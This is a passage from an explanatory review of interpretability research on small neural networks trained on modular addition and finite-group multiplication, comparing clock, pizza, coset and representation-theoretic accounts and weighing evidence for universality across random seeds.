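| 1 | 0.5 | 0.513 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.999 |

McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as the set of numbers that one reaches from a centre *c* by taking a limited number of steps of size *d* in either direction:

{*c* − *rd*, …, *c* − *d*, *c*, *c* + *d*, …, *c* + *sd*}.

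The step size *d* turns the wave by the smallest possible amount. In the example modulo 67, *d* is 6. The wave is positive within 16 steps of its peak, so after the ReLU this neuron responds to 33 of the 67 numbers, and most strongly to those the fewest steps from the peak.

In the proposed algorithm, the network uses a handful of frequencies. For each frequency, neurons with many different phases together favour an approximate coset centred on the right answer. The last layer adds up the contributions from all the frequencies. A wrong answer may be close to the centre for one frequency, but it is unlikely to be close for all of them, so the right answer gets the highest total.

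The team also estimated how many frequencies this takes. If a network draws its frequencies at random and weights them equally, slightly more than ln *n* of them give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by more than 15% of its own value. For a modulus of *n* = 59, that means five frequencies. The derivation uses several approximations, but in the networks they trained, the number of frequencies did grow with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted, for moduli up to several thousand.

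The argument's weak point is its broad definition of an approximate coset. A wave is always positive on an unbroken run of steps around its peak, so every simple neuron automatically activates on an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is short because the definition is so powerful. In the ordinary theorem, a coset can narrow 91 candidates to seven, while an approximate coset may contain half of all the numbers. The evidence therefore comes from the measurements showing that the neurons are simple, and the cosets add a way of describing them.

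The original account already contained most of the shared template. According to Zhong and colleagues, clock and pizza networks both add up waves cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*) over several frequencies, but compute each wave differently. The approximate theorem does not specify how a network computes each wave, and McCracken and colleagues accept that quite different circuits can do it. One can therefore accept their unification and still hold that clock and pizza are different algorithms at a finer level.

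One of their arguments supports the theory less than they suggest. When they trained networks to add modulo 66, all the architectures preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, which they call strong evidence that networks attempt something like the Chinese Remainder Theorem. But when they trained networks without attention from 100,000 seeds, the frequencies turned up equally often modulo 91, where exact cosets exist, and modulo 89, where none do. They count this as strong evidence too, because it suggests networks learn the same thing in both cases, but a preference for exact cosets and the absence of one can't both strongly support the same theory.

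### The disc and the torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take all the neurons of one frequency and treat their pre-activations as coordinates, so each input pair (*a*, *b*) becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. They then ask what shape the 3,481 points form.

For simple neurons, the phases determine the shape. If both phases of each neuron are equal, the formula for the cosine of a sum gives

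cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ) = (cos *wa* + cos *wb*) · cos φ − (sin *wa* + sin *wb*) · sin φ.

The neurons differ only in φ, so each is a weighted sum of the same two quantities, cos *wa* + cos *wb* and sin *wa* + sin *wb*. These are the coordinates of the sum of the two points on the circle. The input pairs therefore lie on a flat disc, the pizza, however many neurons there are.

If the two phases vary independently, the neurons are mixtures of four quantities: cos *wa*, sin *wa*, cos *wb* and sin *wb*. The points then form a torus, the surface of a ring, with one circular direction for *a* and another for *b*. Adding the coordinates for *a* to those for *b* turns the torus into the disc:

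(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄) → (*x*₁ + *x*₃, *x*₂ + *x*₄).

The disc is therefore a linear projection of the torus, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the two as members of one class of shapes.

The clock's intermediate form is a different shape, a circle with coordinates cos *w*(*a*+*b*) and sin *w*(*a*+*b*). It can't occur under the theorem's assumptions, because these coordinates contain products such as cos *wa* · cos *wb*, and simple neurons contain no products. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether real networks build clocks, since that depends on whether their neurons are simple.

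The measurements on the published networks are better evidence. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analysed one frequency of the clock network released by Zhong and colleagues, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance in the pre-activations, and the points formed a disc. The result was the same for the pizza network. If the clock network's attention had multiplied the inputs and passed the products on, the points should have formed a ring with an empty middle. In a network that receives its two inputs side by side, four components explained about 25% each, as expected for a torus.

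The theorem covers only exact cases. Even slightly unequal phases give four dimensions instead of two, so a real network with nearly equal phases has a very flat torus. For the published clock network, the 99% figure implies that a neuron's two phases typically differ by less than about 12 degrees, or two of the 59 steps around the circle.

### How the ReLU layer turns a disc into an answer

A disc before the ReLU does not explain how the network gets from there to the logits. Zhong and colleagues had run the pizza's ReLU layer on every input and checked that it doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the layer does this in transformers with constant attention.

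With equal phases, a simple neuron's pre-activation can also be written as

2 cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) · cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ).

The part that depends on *a* − *b* is the same for every neuron of the frequency. Its size scales the neurons' combined output, which gives the pizza factor |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)|. What remains is a sum over neurons of ReLU(cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)) · cos(*wc* + 2φ). If the phases cover the circle evenly, this sum approximates an integral:

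∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)) · cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*),

taken over a full turn of φ. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve. Its phase determines the rectangle's position and height, and the size of its weights determines the width. The ReLU layer is doing numerical integration.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%. They also used their explanation to bound the error for all inputs without running the network on them. The bounds were 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, depending on the frequency. These bounds are loose, but any bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures part of what the layer does.

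They then trained 150 more networks from other seeds. In 100 of the 151, every neuron wrote the same frequency that it read, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among 512 neurons. Within those 100 networks, the sum was within 10% of the integral for 82% of the frequencies. So the account describes most networks of this design, but changing only the seed produces some that it fits poorly.

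The logits were less pizza-like than expected. Since these networks have constant attention, they should be pizzas. Yet the pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the closely studied network's logits, and the clock formula explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced this to the ReLU, which they split into a linear half and an absolute-value half, ReLU(*x*) = (*x* + |*x*|)/2. The output of the absolute-value half alone fitted the pizza formula at 99% and the clock formula at 85%. The rest comes from a faint second frequency in each neuron, usually twice its main one, which adds a term proportional to

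−cos *w*(*a*−*b*) · cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*).

This is the formula that Zhong and colleagues found for their accompanying pizzas, which help most where the main circles are weakest. If this term's weight is about 0.42 times the pizza term's, the combined factor multiplying cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*) stays between about 0.42 and 0.72, whereas the pizza factor alone runs from 0 to 1. A network can therefore compute the way a pizza does and still produce logits that look like a clock's.

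Unequal phases have a similar effect. If a neuron's second phase exceeds its first by 2ε, its factor becomes |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2 − ε)|, which moves its blind spot to different input pairs. Neurons with different phase gaps therefore compensate for one another's blind spots. If the two phases are fully independent, the factors average out to a constant and leave exactly the clock's formula, even though the network never multiplies *a* by *b*. This would explain why the networks with side-by-side inputs that Sager and colleagues trained had such high distance irrelevance. It also means that we can't tell from the logits whether a network multiplies its inputs.

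### The comparison of 703 networks per architecture

A single clock and a single pizza could be atypical, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the neurons of all 703 of their networks for each architecture. The architectures include the two kinds of transformer and two kinds of network without attention, one that adds the two embeddings and one that concatenates them (places them side by side). For each neuron, they recorded the input pair that activates it most. A neuron with equal phases for the two inputs peaks at a pair where *a* = *b*, so a plot of these pairs shows how closely the phases agree. In the networks that add the embeddings, the peaks lay exactly on the diagonal *a* = *b*. They clustered around it with a modest spread in both kinds of transformer and were scattered widely in the networks that concatenate the embeddings.

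The team compared these distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as samples from them become easier to tell apart. They also applied it to the two metrics from *The Clock and the Pizza*.

| Networks compared | Location of peaks | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.208 | 0.775 |
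| Constant attention and added inputs | 0.097 | 0.753 | 1.273 |
| Ordinary attention and added inputs | 0.124 | 0.708 | 0.969 |
| Constant attention and concatenated inputs | 0.199 | 1.226 | 1.350 |
| Ordinary attention and concatenated inputs | 0.172 | 1.099 | 1.236 |
| Added and concatenated inputs | 0.289 | 1.249 | 1.347 |

The paper gives two values for its most important number, the distance between the two kinds of transformer. It is 0.0237 in the caption to the plot of the peaks and 0.0338 in the appendix. A second version of the measure, which uses the centre of each neuron's activity instead of its peak, also has two values (0.0181 and 0.0210). The conclusion holds with either set of values, because every other distance is at least two and a half times as large.

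All the differences are statistically significant, but with samples of up to 20,000 points even a trivial difference will be, so the sizes matter more than the p-values. The sizes support the team's claim for the location of the peaks but not for gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the two kinds of transformer as very close under all metrics, but they label the gap of 0.775 a "very strong difference" in their appendix.

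The appendix is also hard to reconcile with the claim that both kinds of transformer add vectors as the pizza does. The main text describes the transformers as nearly the same as the networks with added inputs, but the conclusion in the appendix, based on the older metrics, is that they are far from vector addition. The discrepancy measure may explain part of this conflict. A network whose logits depend only on the sum of the embeddings always scores exactly 1 on gradient symmetricity, so a transformer that scores 0.98 is easy to distinguish from it even though the two behave almost identically. A large discrepancy shows that two groups can be told apart, but not necessarily that they work very differently.

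Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared shapes using Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities, in that order. A disc has (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). Since a network gives a finite cloud of points, the team used persistent homology, which joins points within a set distance of one another, gradually increases that distance, and keeps the pieces, loops and cavities that persist over a wide range of distances.

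They did this for 100 seeds of each design, with one, two and three layers. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the networks with added inputs mostly formed discs, and the networks with concatenated inputs formed tori. Later layers formed discs or circles. If ordinary attention produced clocks, circles should have been common in the first layer of the transformers that use it. But the method often misses small holes. It reported discs in the logits of some networks, and the team found a small hole in every case they checked by hand. Betti numbers also don't measure distances, so two networks with the same numbers may still arrange their inputs differently.

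### What the older metrics measure, and what remains of the clock

On the two older metrics, networks that add their inputs and networks that concatenate them score at opposite extremes. Networks with ordinary attention are spread between those extremes, depending on how far their neurons have moved off the diagonal. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the metrics measure whether a neuron's two phases are equal, not whether the network is a clock or a pizza. This conclusion fits the integral above, which shows that unequal phases alone can make logits clock-like.

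The two kinds of transformer overlap on both metrics, but this is weaker evidence against the clock than it seems, because Zhong and colleagues never claimed that ordinary attention always leads to a clock. They found a pizza in a wide network with ordinary attention and suspected that hybrids exist, so they would also expect the two groups to overlap. Refuting them requires showing that the networks at the clock end of the range do not multiply their inputs.

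The team's own evidence on this point is mixed. In transformers with ordinary attention, they found that some first-layer neurons combine a simple wave with a second-order wave in *a* + *b*, which requires a product. They describe attention as a nonlinearity too weak to make every neuron second-order, so these networks do multiply, but only a little. When Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles of Model B, the published clock network, its accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer from the neurons' activity, which is strongest when *a* is close to *b*, that the logits of clock networks must depend on *a* − *b* too. But in the networks that Yip and colleagues studied, a second frequency can cancel most of that dependence. It is still unknown whether Model B cancels it with a second frequency, with its few second-order neurons or with both, and the answer would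 determine how much of the clock interpretation is correct.

The concatenated networks are a different kind of exception, because they learn a torus where the others learn a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reconcile this with universality by calling the disc a projection of the torus. But the projection loses information. On a 12-hour dial, it sends both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 to the centre of the disc, while the torus keeps them apart. A network with a disc must therefore use other frequencies to tell such inputs apart, which a network with a torus doesn't need to do. This difference affects which inputs are hard, so it is at least as interesting as the one between clock and pizza. It doesn't contradict strong universality, because the two kinds of network have different architectures.

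The team's broadest claim is that all four architectures approximate the same map from the torus to the circle, which takes the points for *a* and *b* to the point for *a* + *b*. This map is modular addition written in terms of circles, so any accurate network that places its inputs on a circle has to compute something close to it. The claim is probably true, but it adds little to the fact that the networks are accurate.

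### Non-circular solutions and independent evidence

About two thirds of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had non-circular embeddings. McCracken and colleagues say they have explained why. They plotted the embeddings of a network trained to add modulo 91 along pairs of principal components. When both components had the same frequency, the numbers formed a circle. When they had different frequencies, such as 35 and 8, the numbers traced a Lissajous curve. On this account, a plot is non-circular because it pairs components from different circles.

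This explains the looping curves well, but it probably doesn't explain every non-circular network. Zhong and colleagues computed circularity for each component separately, so a network passes their test if each component has one clean frequency, however the components are paired. The networks that failed must have had components with mixed frequencies, and the example modulo 91 does not show why. The fits of simple neurons across many training settings are better evidence that most networks use waves of some kind. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues limit their result to networks whose embeddings meet certain conditions.

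Both re-analyses come from largely the same people. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a further abstract from the team, makes the strongest claim, that networks converge to one algorithmic and geometric solution across architectures, seeds and hyperparameters. The torus in the concatenated networks is hard to reconcile with "one geometric solution". As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the 703-network comparison, and Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

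The closest thing to independent support is a theoretical study of how two-layer networks learn the task, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the finding that each neuron settles on one frequency with aligned phases, and proves that when the phases are spread symmetrically, the noisy signals of single neurons combine by something like a majority vote. This agrees with the picture of simple neurons and with the integral that Yip and colleagues found. But the theory covers only two-layer networks, and the dispute is about what ordinary attention does in a transformer.

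Other researchers have not yet taken a side on whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites them as proof that one task has several algorithmic solutions. It also cites the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as unifying them, but tests neither claim. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which builds on the same small transformer to study how models transfer knowledge between languages, still describes its mechanism as the clock and treats the circuit as well understood.

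## Networks that multiply group elements: one family of solutions, different members

Two networks that add modulo 113 with different frequencies may have learned much the same thing. Multiplying every number by 5 (modulo 113) keeps all the sums correct but changes every frequency to another. No frequency is special, so a difference in frequency can be little more than a difference in labels. This makes modular addition a poor test of strong universality, the claim that similar networks learn the same specific features. A better test needs a task with several solutions that relabelling cannot turn into one another, and ideally a complete list of those solutions before training starts. Chughtai and colleagues found such tasks by generalising from modular addition to finite groups.

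### Groups and their representations

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, so (*ab*)*c* equals *a*(*bc*). The set has an identity element, which changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. For example, the rotations that leave a regular 12-sided polygon looking the same form a group. They are the turns by multiples of 30°, and combining them works like adding hours on a clock face. This is a cyclic group, and so is addition modulo 113, which is called C113. Including the polygon's reflections gives a dihedral group, in which order matters, since turning a triangle and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it first. Order also matters in S5, the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects.

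A representation assigns a matrix ρ(*g*) to every group element *g*, so that multiplying the matrices for *a* and *b* gives the matrix for *ab*. For rotations, the obvious choice is the 2 × 2 matrix that turns the plane by the same angle. For S5, one can use 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates the way each permutation shuffles the five objects. But every shuffle leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so this representation splits into a one-dimensional part, which assigns 1 to every permutation, and a four-dimensional part, called the standard representation. The standard representation is irreducible, meaning it does not split further.

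Every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations. S5 has six besides the trivial one, which assigns 1 to everything. The sign representation assigns +1 to permutations built from an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. Multiplying the standard matrices by the sign gives a second four-dimensional representation, called "standard-sign". Of the remaining three, two have dimension five and one has dimension six.

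The character of a group element in a representation is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries. A rotation by an angle θ has the character 2 cos θ. In the standard representation of S5, the character of a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. The character never exceeds the dimension of the representation, and equals it only when the matrix is the identity.

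### The algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use this last fact to find the answer *c* = *ab*. They call their algorithm group composition via representations, and it has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn the inputs *a* and *b* into the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. The ReLU layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. The last layer multiplies the result by ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the inverse of *c*, and takes the trace:

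logit(*c*) = tr(ρ(*ab*) ρ(*c*⁻¹)) = tr ρ(*abc*⁻¹).

If *c* is the right answer, *abc*⁻¹ is the identity element and the trace of ρ(*abc*⁻¹) is as large as possible. The third step needs no nonlinearity, because for a given *c* this trace is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(*ab*).

For S5 and the standard representation, the logit for *c* is the number of objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same place, minus one. The right answer agrees with *ab* on all five objects and scores 4. The closest wrong answers differ from it by one swap, so they agree on three objects and score 2.

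Other representations give different gaps between the scores of right and wrong answers. The table lists the scores, which follow from the characters of S5, next to the results for 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained from different seeds.

| Representation of S5 | Dimension | Score of the right answer | Best score of a wrong answer | Learned across 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | Among the two most common |
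| Standard | 4 | 4 | 2 | Among the two most common |
| Standard-sign | 4 | 4 | 1 | Less often |
| Two of dimension five | 5 | 5 | 1 | Less often |
| Dimension six | 6 | 6 | 1 | Never |

The sign representation gives the top score to half of all the answers, so it cannot solve the task alone, but each of the others can. A network can also use several representations at once and add up their scores.

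Modular addition is the case where the group is cyclic. Each frequency *k* gives a two-dimensional representation ρ, whose matrix ρ(*a*) rotates the plane by *wa*, with *w* = 2π*k*/*n*. The entries of ρ(*a*) are cos *wa* and ±sin *wa*, and the cosine and sine are the coordinates of the number's point on the circle. Multiplying ρ(*a*) by ρ(*b*) gives the angle-addition identities, and the trace of ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(−*c*) is 2 cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*), twice the logit of the clock.

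The algorithm specifies what the ReLU layer computes but not how. For the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number, four units can compute the product exactly. Writing *s* for the sign,

2 · *s*(*a*) · *s*(*b*) = ReLU(*s*(*a*) + *s*(*b*)) + ReLU(−*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*)) − ReLU(*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*)) − ReLU(*s*(*b*) − *s*(*a*)).

Chughtai and colleagues found units of these four types, and often exactly four units. They did not work out the circuit for larger matrices, but suspected that the ReLU units only approximate the product.

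### Evidence from one S5 network

They first examined a single network without attention, trained on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of elements of S5. They correlated its logits with the scores that each representation predicts. The correlation was 0.767 for the standard representation, 0.509 for the sign representation, and zero for the rest. Together, these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

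The sign score complements the standard score because the wrong answers that come closest in the standard representation are one swap away from the right answer, so they always have the opposite sign. The correlations imply that the network gives the sign score about two thirds of the weight of the standard score. With these weights, the smallest gap between the right answer and a wrong one grows from 2 to 3.

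The weights are consistent with the same explanation. Each embedding matrix could have rank 120 but has rank 17, which is 4² + 1², the total number of entries in a 4 × 4 matrix of the standard representation and a 1 × 1 matrix of the sign representation. Of the 128 hidden units, 119 handled only the standard representation, seven handled only the sign representation, and two never became active.

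Ablations (experiments that delete parts of a network) are stronger evidence, because they show which parts the answers depend on. The intact network's loss was about 0.000002, compared with 4.8 for random guessing. Deleting the standard scores from the logits raised the loss to 7.23, and deleting the sign scores raised it to 0.0006. When Chughtai and colleagues instead kept only these two sets of scores, the loss was 70% lower than the intact network's. The unexplained 15% of the logits therefore did not help the network's accuracy.

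The hidden layer matches this account less closely. Only 11.3% of the variance in the standard units came from ρ(*ab*), the product the algorithm needs. Most of the rest came from ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) separately. Deleting those parts did not affect the loss, but deleting the ρ(*ab*) part raised it to 7.55. The network therefore depends on information about the product, but the ablations do not show whether the ReLU layer obtains it by anything like matrix multiplication.

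### Other groups, architectures and seeds

Chughtai and colleagues then trained 56 networks. For each of seven groups, they trained a network without attention and a one-layer transformer, using four seeds for each. They listed each network's "key" representations, those whose predicted scores had a correlation above 0.005 with the logits. The table gives the range over the four seeds, and the last column gives the range over both architectures.

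| Group | Elements | Non-trivial representations | Key representations without attention | Key representations in transformers | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C113 | 113 | 56 | 10–15 | 3–4 | 93–98% |
| C118 | 118 | 59 | 11–12 | 3–5 | 97–99% |
| D59 (dihedral) | 118 | 30 | 9–12 | 3–5 | 46–68% |
| D61 (dihedral) | 122 | 31 | 11–15 | 3–9 | 41–59% |
| S5 | 120 | 6 | 2–4 | 2 | 39–85% |
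| S6 | 720 | 10 | 3–5 | 1–2 | 35–66% |
| A5 (even permutations in S5) | 60 | 4 | 3–4 | 1–3 | 25–63% |

In every group, the representations a network learned varied with the seed. Among the four S5 networks without attention, two learned the sign and standard representations, one learned those two and a five-dimensional representation, and one learned the sign, both four-dimensional representations and a five-dimensional one. Half of the S5 transformers learned the sign and standard representations, and the other half learned sign and standard-sign. In the cyclic and dihedral groups, which have many more representations, no two seeds of the same architecture gave the same set.

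Transformers learned fewer representations than networks without attention, even though they have more parameters. The exact counts are uncertain because the threshold for counting a representation is so low. A representation with a correlation of 0.005 accounts for less than 0.01% of the variance in the logits, so some of the 15 representations in a C113 network may contribute almost nothing to its output.

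The last column matters more for the claim that every network runs the proposed algorithm. The main S5 network's 84.8% is the highest figure for that group. Three other seeds of the same design reached 39%, 59% and 60%, and the 59% network had learned the same two representations as the main one. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the ReLU layer, which multiplies imperfectly and leaves by-products that affect the logits. Their other test supports this for most networks. When they kept only the parts of the hidden layer that the algorithm predicts, the loss usually stayed small, and in S5 it fell far below that of the intact network.

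There are exceptions. In one C118 transformer, this procedure raised the loss from almost zero to 1.0, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 37%. In one D61 transformer, it raised the loss to 0.38. Both networks generalised almost perfectly, so they must rely on something the analysis left out, perhaps a representation below the threshold or a different use of the hidden layer. The statement that "all our networks implement" the algorithm therefore describes the trend fairly but is too strong as a claim about every network.

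### Are simpler representations more common?

Strong universality failed because networks did not reliably learn the simplest adequate representations. In S5 networks, five-dimensional representations appeared about as often as standard-sign, although Chughtai and colleagues had expected only representations of dimension four or less, since four is the lowest dimension that can solve the task. The standard representation was more common than standard-sign, although the two have the same dimension and standard-sign performs better for a given total size of the weights. In the table of scores, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 1 for standard-sign and 2 for standard, which suggests why standard-sign performs better.

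The networks still showed a loose statistical tendency to learn low-dimensional representations. The sign representation consistently formed first, at around epoch 250 in the main network (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while the standard representation formed at around epoch 50,000. But the other representations did not form strictly in order of dimension. In one A5 network, a five-dimensional representation formed before the four-dimensional one.

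Changing the width of the hidden layer between 32 and 256 units had no noticeable effect on which representations an S5 network learned. However, some narrow networks discarded the sign representation late in training and used the space for a larger one, so the representations found in a network can depend on when training stops.

The six-dimensional representation seems to be absent because of this training setup, not because of S5 itself. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied networks whose units square their input, with a different penalty on the weights. They proved that for S5 the network with the largest possible margin (the gap between the right logit and the best wrong one, for weights of a given size) has units for every non-trivial representation. Their trained S5 networks came close to this margin, and larger representations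 had more units. The proof assumes at least 1,190 units for S5, and Chughtai and colleagues used 128, so width may be part of the explanation. Varying the width between 32 and 256 would not have revealed this.

A theoretical study also points towards large representations. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended their analysis of modular addition to all finite groups. They proved that, in an idealised version of early training on the full multiplication table, each squaring unit almost surely settles on one irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. In their experiments on S4, the group of permutations of four objects, higher-dimensional representations attracted more units. They attribute this to the random starting weights, which have a larger component in these representations because the matrices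 have more entries.

This conflicts less with the S5 results than it seems to, because He and colleagues counted units while Chughtai and colleagues counted networks. The sign representation appeared in most S5 networks but occupied only seven of the main network's 128 units. If each unit settles on a representation partly at random, a very wide network should contain every representation, and two seeds should produce almost the same mixture. Differences between seeds would then come largely from narrow width, and from weight decay or limited data removing some representations during training.

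The order of learning may also be less arbitrary than the S5 experiments suggest. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, proved that two-layer networks that start from vanishingly small weights learn one irreducible representation at a time. The order depends on how strongly each representation is present in the vectors that encode the inputs, not on the seed. Chughtai and colleagues' networks started from weights of ordinary size, so the theorem does not contradict their finding that the order varies.

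### Weak universality and the periodic table

Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for universality mixed. Representation theory describes the whole family of solutions, but which members a network used, how many it used, and the order in which they formed varied with the random seed, so universality held only in the weak sense.

S5 provides the best evidence against strong universality, because no relabelling of its elements turns the standard representation into standard-sign or into a five-dimensional one. To the extent that a network's logits follow the standard representation alone, the wrong answers it scores highest are one swap away from the right one. If they follow standard-sign alone, those answers get the lowest score of all. A researcher who knows which representation a network has learned can therefore predict which mistakes it is closest to making, which can't be done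 from its accuracy.

This is why they thought that a "periodic table" of universal features might still exist for real tasks. For S5, they found two of the six entries in the main network and three more in other networks, so they recommended that interpretability researchers routinely examine many networks. As a first step, they suggested looking for a known language-model circuit in MultiBERT, a set of similar language models trained with different random seeds.

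An obvious weakness of the analogy is that nobody has a complete table for language. Mathematicians had worked out the table for group multiplication long before anyone trained a network on it, so Chughtai and colleagues knew what to look for and when they had found everything in it. A researcher who examined 50 language models and found six circuits for a task would not know whether a seventh exists.

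### What four seeds can show

Four seeds are enough to refute strong universality, since it fails if two networks that differ only in their seed learn different representations, but they are too few to estimate how common each solution is. A representation that forms in 10% of runs will be missing from all four about 66% of the time. With 50 seeds, the chance of missing it falls to about 0.5%. The six-dimensional representation did not appear in any of 50 runs, but its true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

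The same arithmetic applies to the positive claim. Even if all four networks of one design use the algorithm, the true share for that design could still be as low as about half. Pooling the 56 networks strengthens the claim, but it assumes that the groups and architectures behave alike, and the table of explained variance gives some reason to doubt that.

Training may also have attractors, solutions that runs with different seeds tend to reach. The two S5 transformers that learned the sign and standard representations had almost the same test loss, and the algorithm explained 59.06% of the logit variance in one and 59.07% in the other. Two of the S6 transformers matched about as closely. These independent runs apparently reached nearly identical solutions, but four runs per design are too few to tell how regularly this happens.

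A larger sample comes from *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, a 2026 LessWrong post by an author new to the field, who trained one-layer transformers from 138 seeds on each of two groups with 104 elements. One group is dihedral and the other is dicyclic. They have the same characters but different structures. The networks concentrated about 80% of the strength of their embeddings in four or five of 29 representations, close to the three to five that Chughtai and colleagues found in most of their dihedral transformers.

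The seed also affected whether a network found a general solution. On the dihedral group, 129 of the 138 networks generalised, compared with 112 on the dicyclic group, where 17 networks only memorised the training pairs. Each seed changed both the choice of training pairs and the starting weights, so the experiment does not show which was responsible. All 31 dicyclic runs of a network without attention generalised, which suggests that the failures come from the transformer rather than the group.

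McCracken and several co-authors have extended their work on modular addition to dihedral groups. *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, a 2025 workshop paper by McCracken, Wei and colleagues, found that exact and approximate cosets play a key role in networks without attention that learn dihedral multiplication. A 2026 follow-up, *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, makes the stronger claim that networks with and without attention "universally" learn one algorithm. In this algorithm, as in the team's account of modular addition, clusters of units each solve a simplified version of the problem, the last layer adds up their results, and a network needs only a logarithmic number of clusters.

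This claim is compatible with weak universality. Two networks can both divide the problem into parts and combine them, but use different parts. In the dihedral networks of Chughtai and colleagues, for example, each seed produced its own set of representations. The word "universally" applies to the general method, so explaining a particular network still requires finding out which parts it uses. Researchers also disagree about how to describe those parts. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues explain networks trained on S5 and S6 through cosets instead of matrix multiplication.

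## One network, several explanations: cosets, symmetric sets and identifiability

Two networks can seem to differ only because two analysts describe them differently. The clearest case is networks trained on S5. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks turn permutations into matrices and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues rebuilt the set-up and trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. They concluded that the networks instead sort permutations into cosets and multiply no matrices, except in the sign representation.

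### Neurons that respond to cosets

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group under the same rule. In S5, the 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, because doing two of them in a row still leaves 1 in place. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset. For example, the numbers that share a remainder form a coset. The cosets of a subgroup are all the same size and together divide up the whole group. Multiplying on the left and on the right usually gives different cosets. If *ab* means "first *a*, then *b*", the right cosets of this subgroup group permutations by where they send 1, and the left cosets group them by which object they send to 1.

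The even permutations form another subgroup, with the odd permutations as its only other coset. The sign-multiplying units that Chughtai and colleagues had found can therefore also be read as coset detectors. A sign neuron that computes ReLU(*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*)) fires only when *a* is even and *b* is odd, which is one of the two cases where the product is odd. A neuron with the signs reversed fires in the other case. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons.

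Even and odd permutations are a special case, because the cosets of the two inputs determine the coset of the product. For other subgroups of S5 they don't, so the networks use pairs of related subgroups. For example, one neuron tests whether the product sends 1 to 5. It adds two numbers, one that depends on where the first input sends 1 and one that depends on which object the second input sends to 5.

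| Object *m* | Contribution if the first input sends 1 to *m* | Contribution if the second input sends *m* to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The product sends 1 to 5 exactly when the first input sends 1 to some object *m* and the second sends *m* to 5, and then the two contributions cancel. In the other 20 of the 25 combinations, the sum is not zero. For instance, if the first input sends 1 to 2 and the second sends 4 to 5, the sum is 4 and the neuron fires. In half of the 20 combinations the sum is negative and the ReLU outputs zero, so the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed.

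Such a pair of neurons fires when the product does not send 1 to 5, and the last layer then lowers the scores of the 24 answers that do send 1 to 5. A full set of pairs covers all 25 statements of the form "the product sends *i* to *j*". No pair lowers the right answer's score, but every wrong answer sends some object to the wrong place, so at least one pair lowers its score.

To find out how many neurons work like this, Stander and colleagues measured coset concentration. For a neuron's response *f* to one of the inputs and a subgroup *H*,

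*C*(*f*, *H*) = (sum over the cosets of *H* of the variance of *f* within each coset) / (variance of *f* over the whole group).

The score is 0 if the response is constant on every coset. For a subgroup with 20 elements and six cosets, one neuron scored 2.96 after 100,000 training steps, so the variance within a coset averaged about half the total. By step 130,000 it scored below 0.00001. S5 has only 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, so a program could try them all for each neuron. Over 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those scored below a millionth. Deleting the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%.

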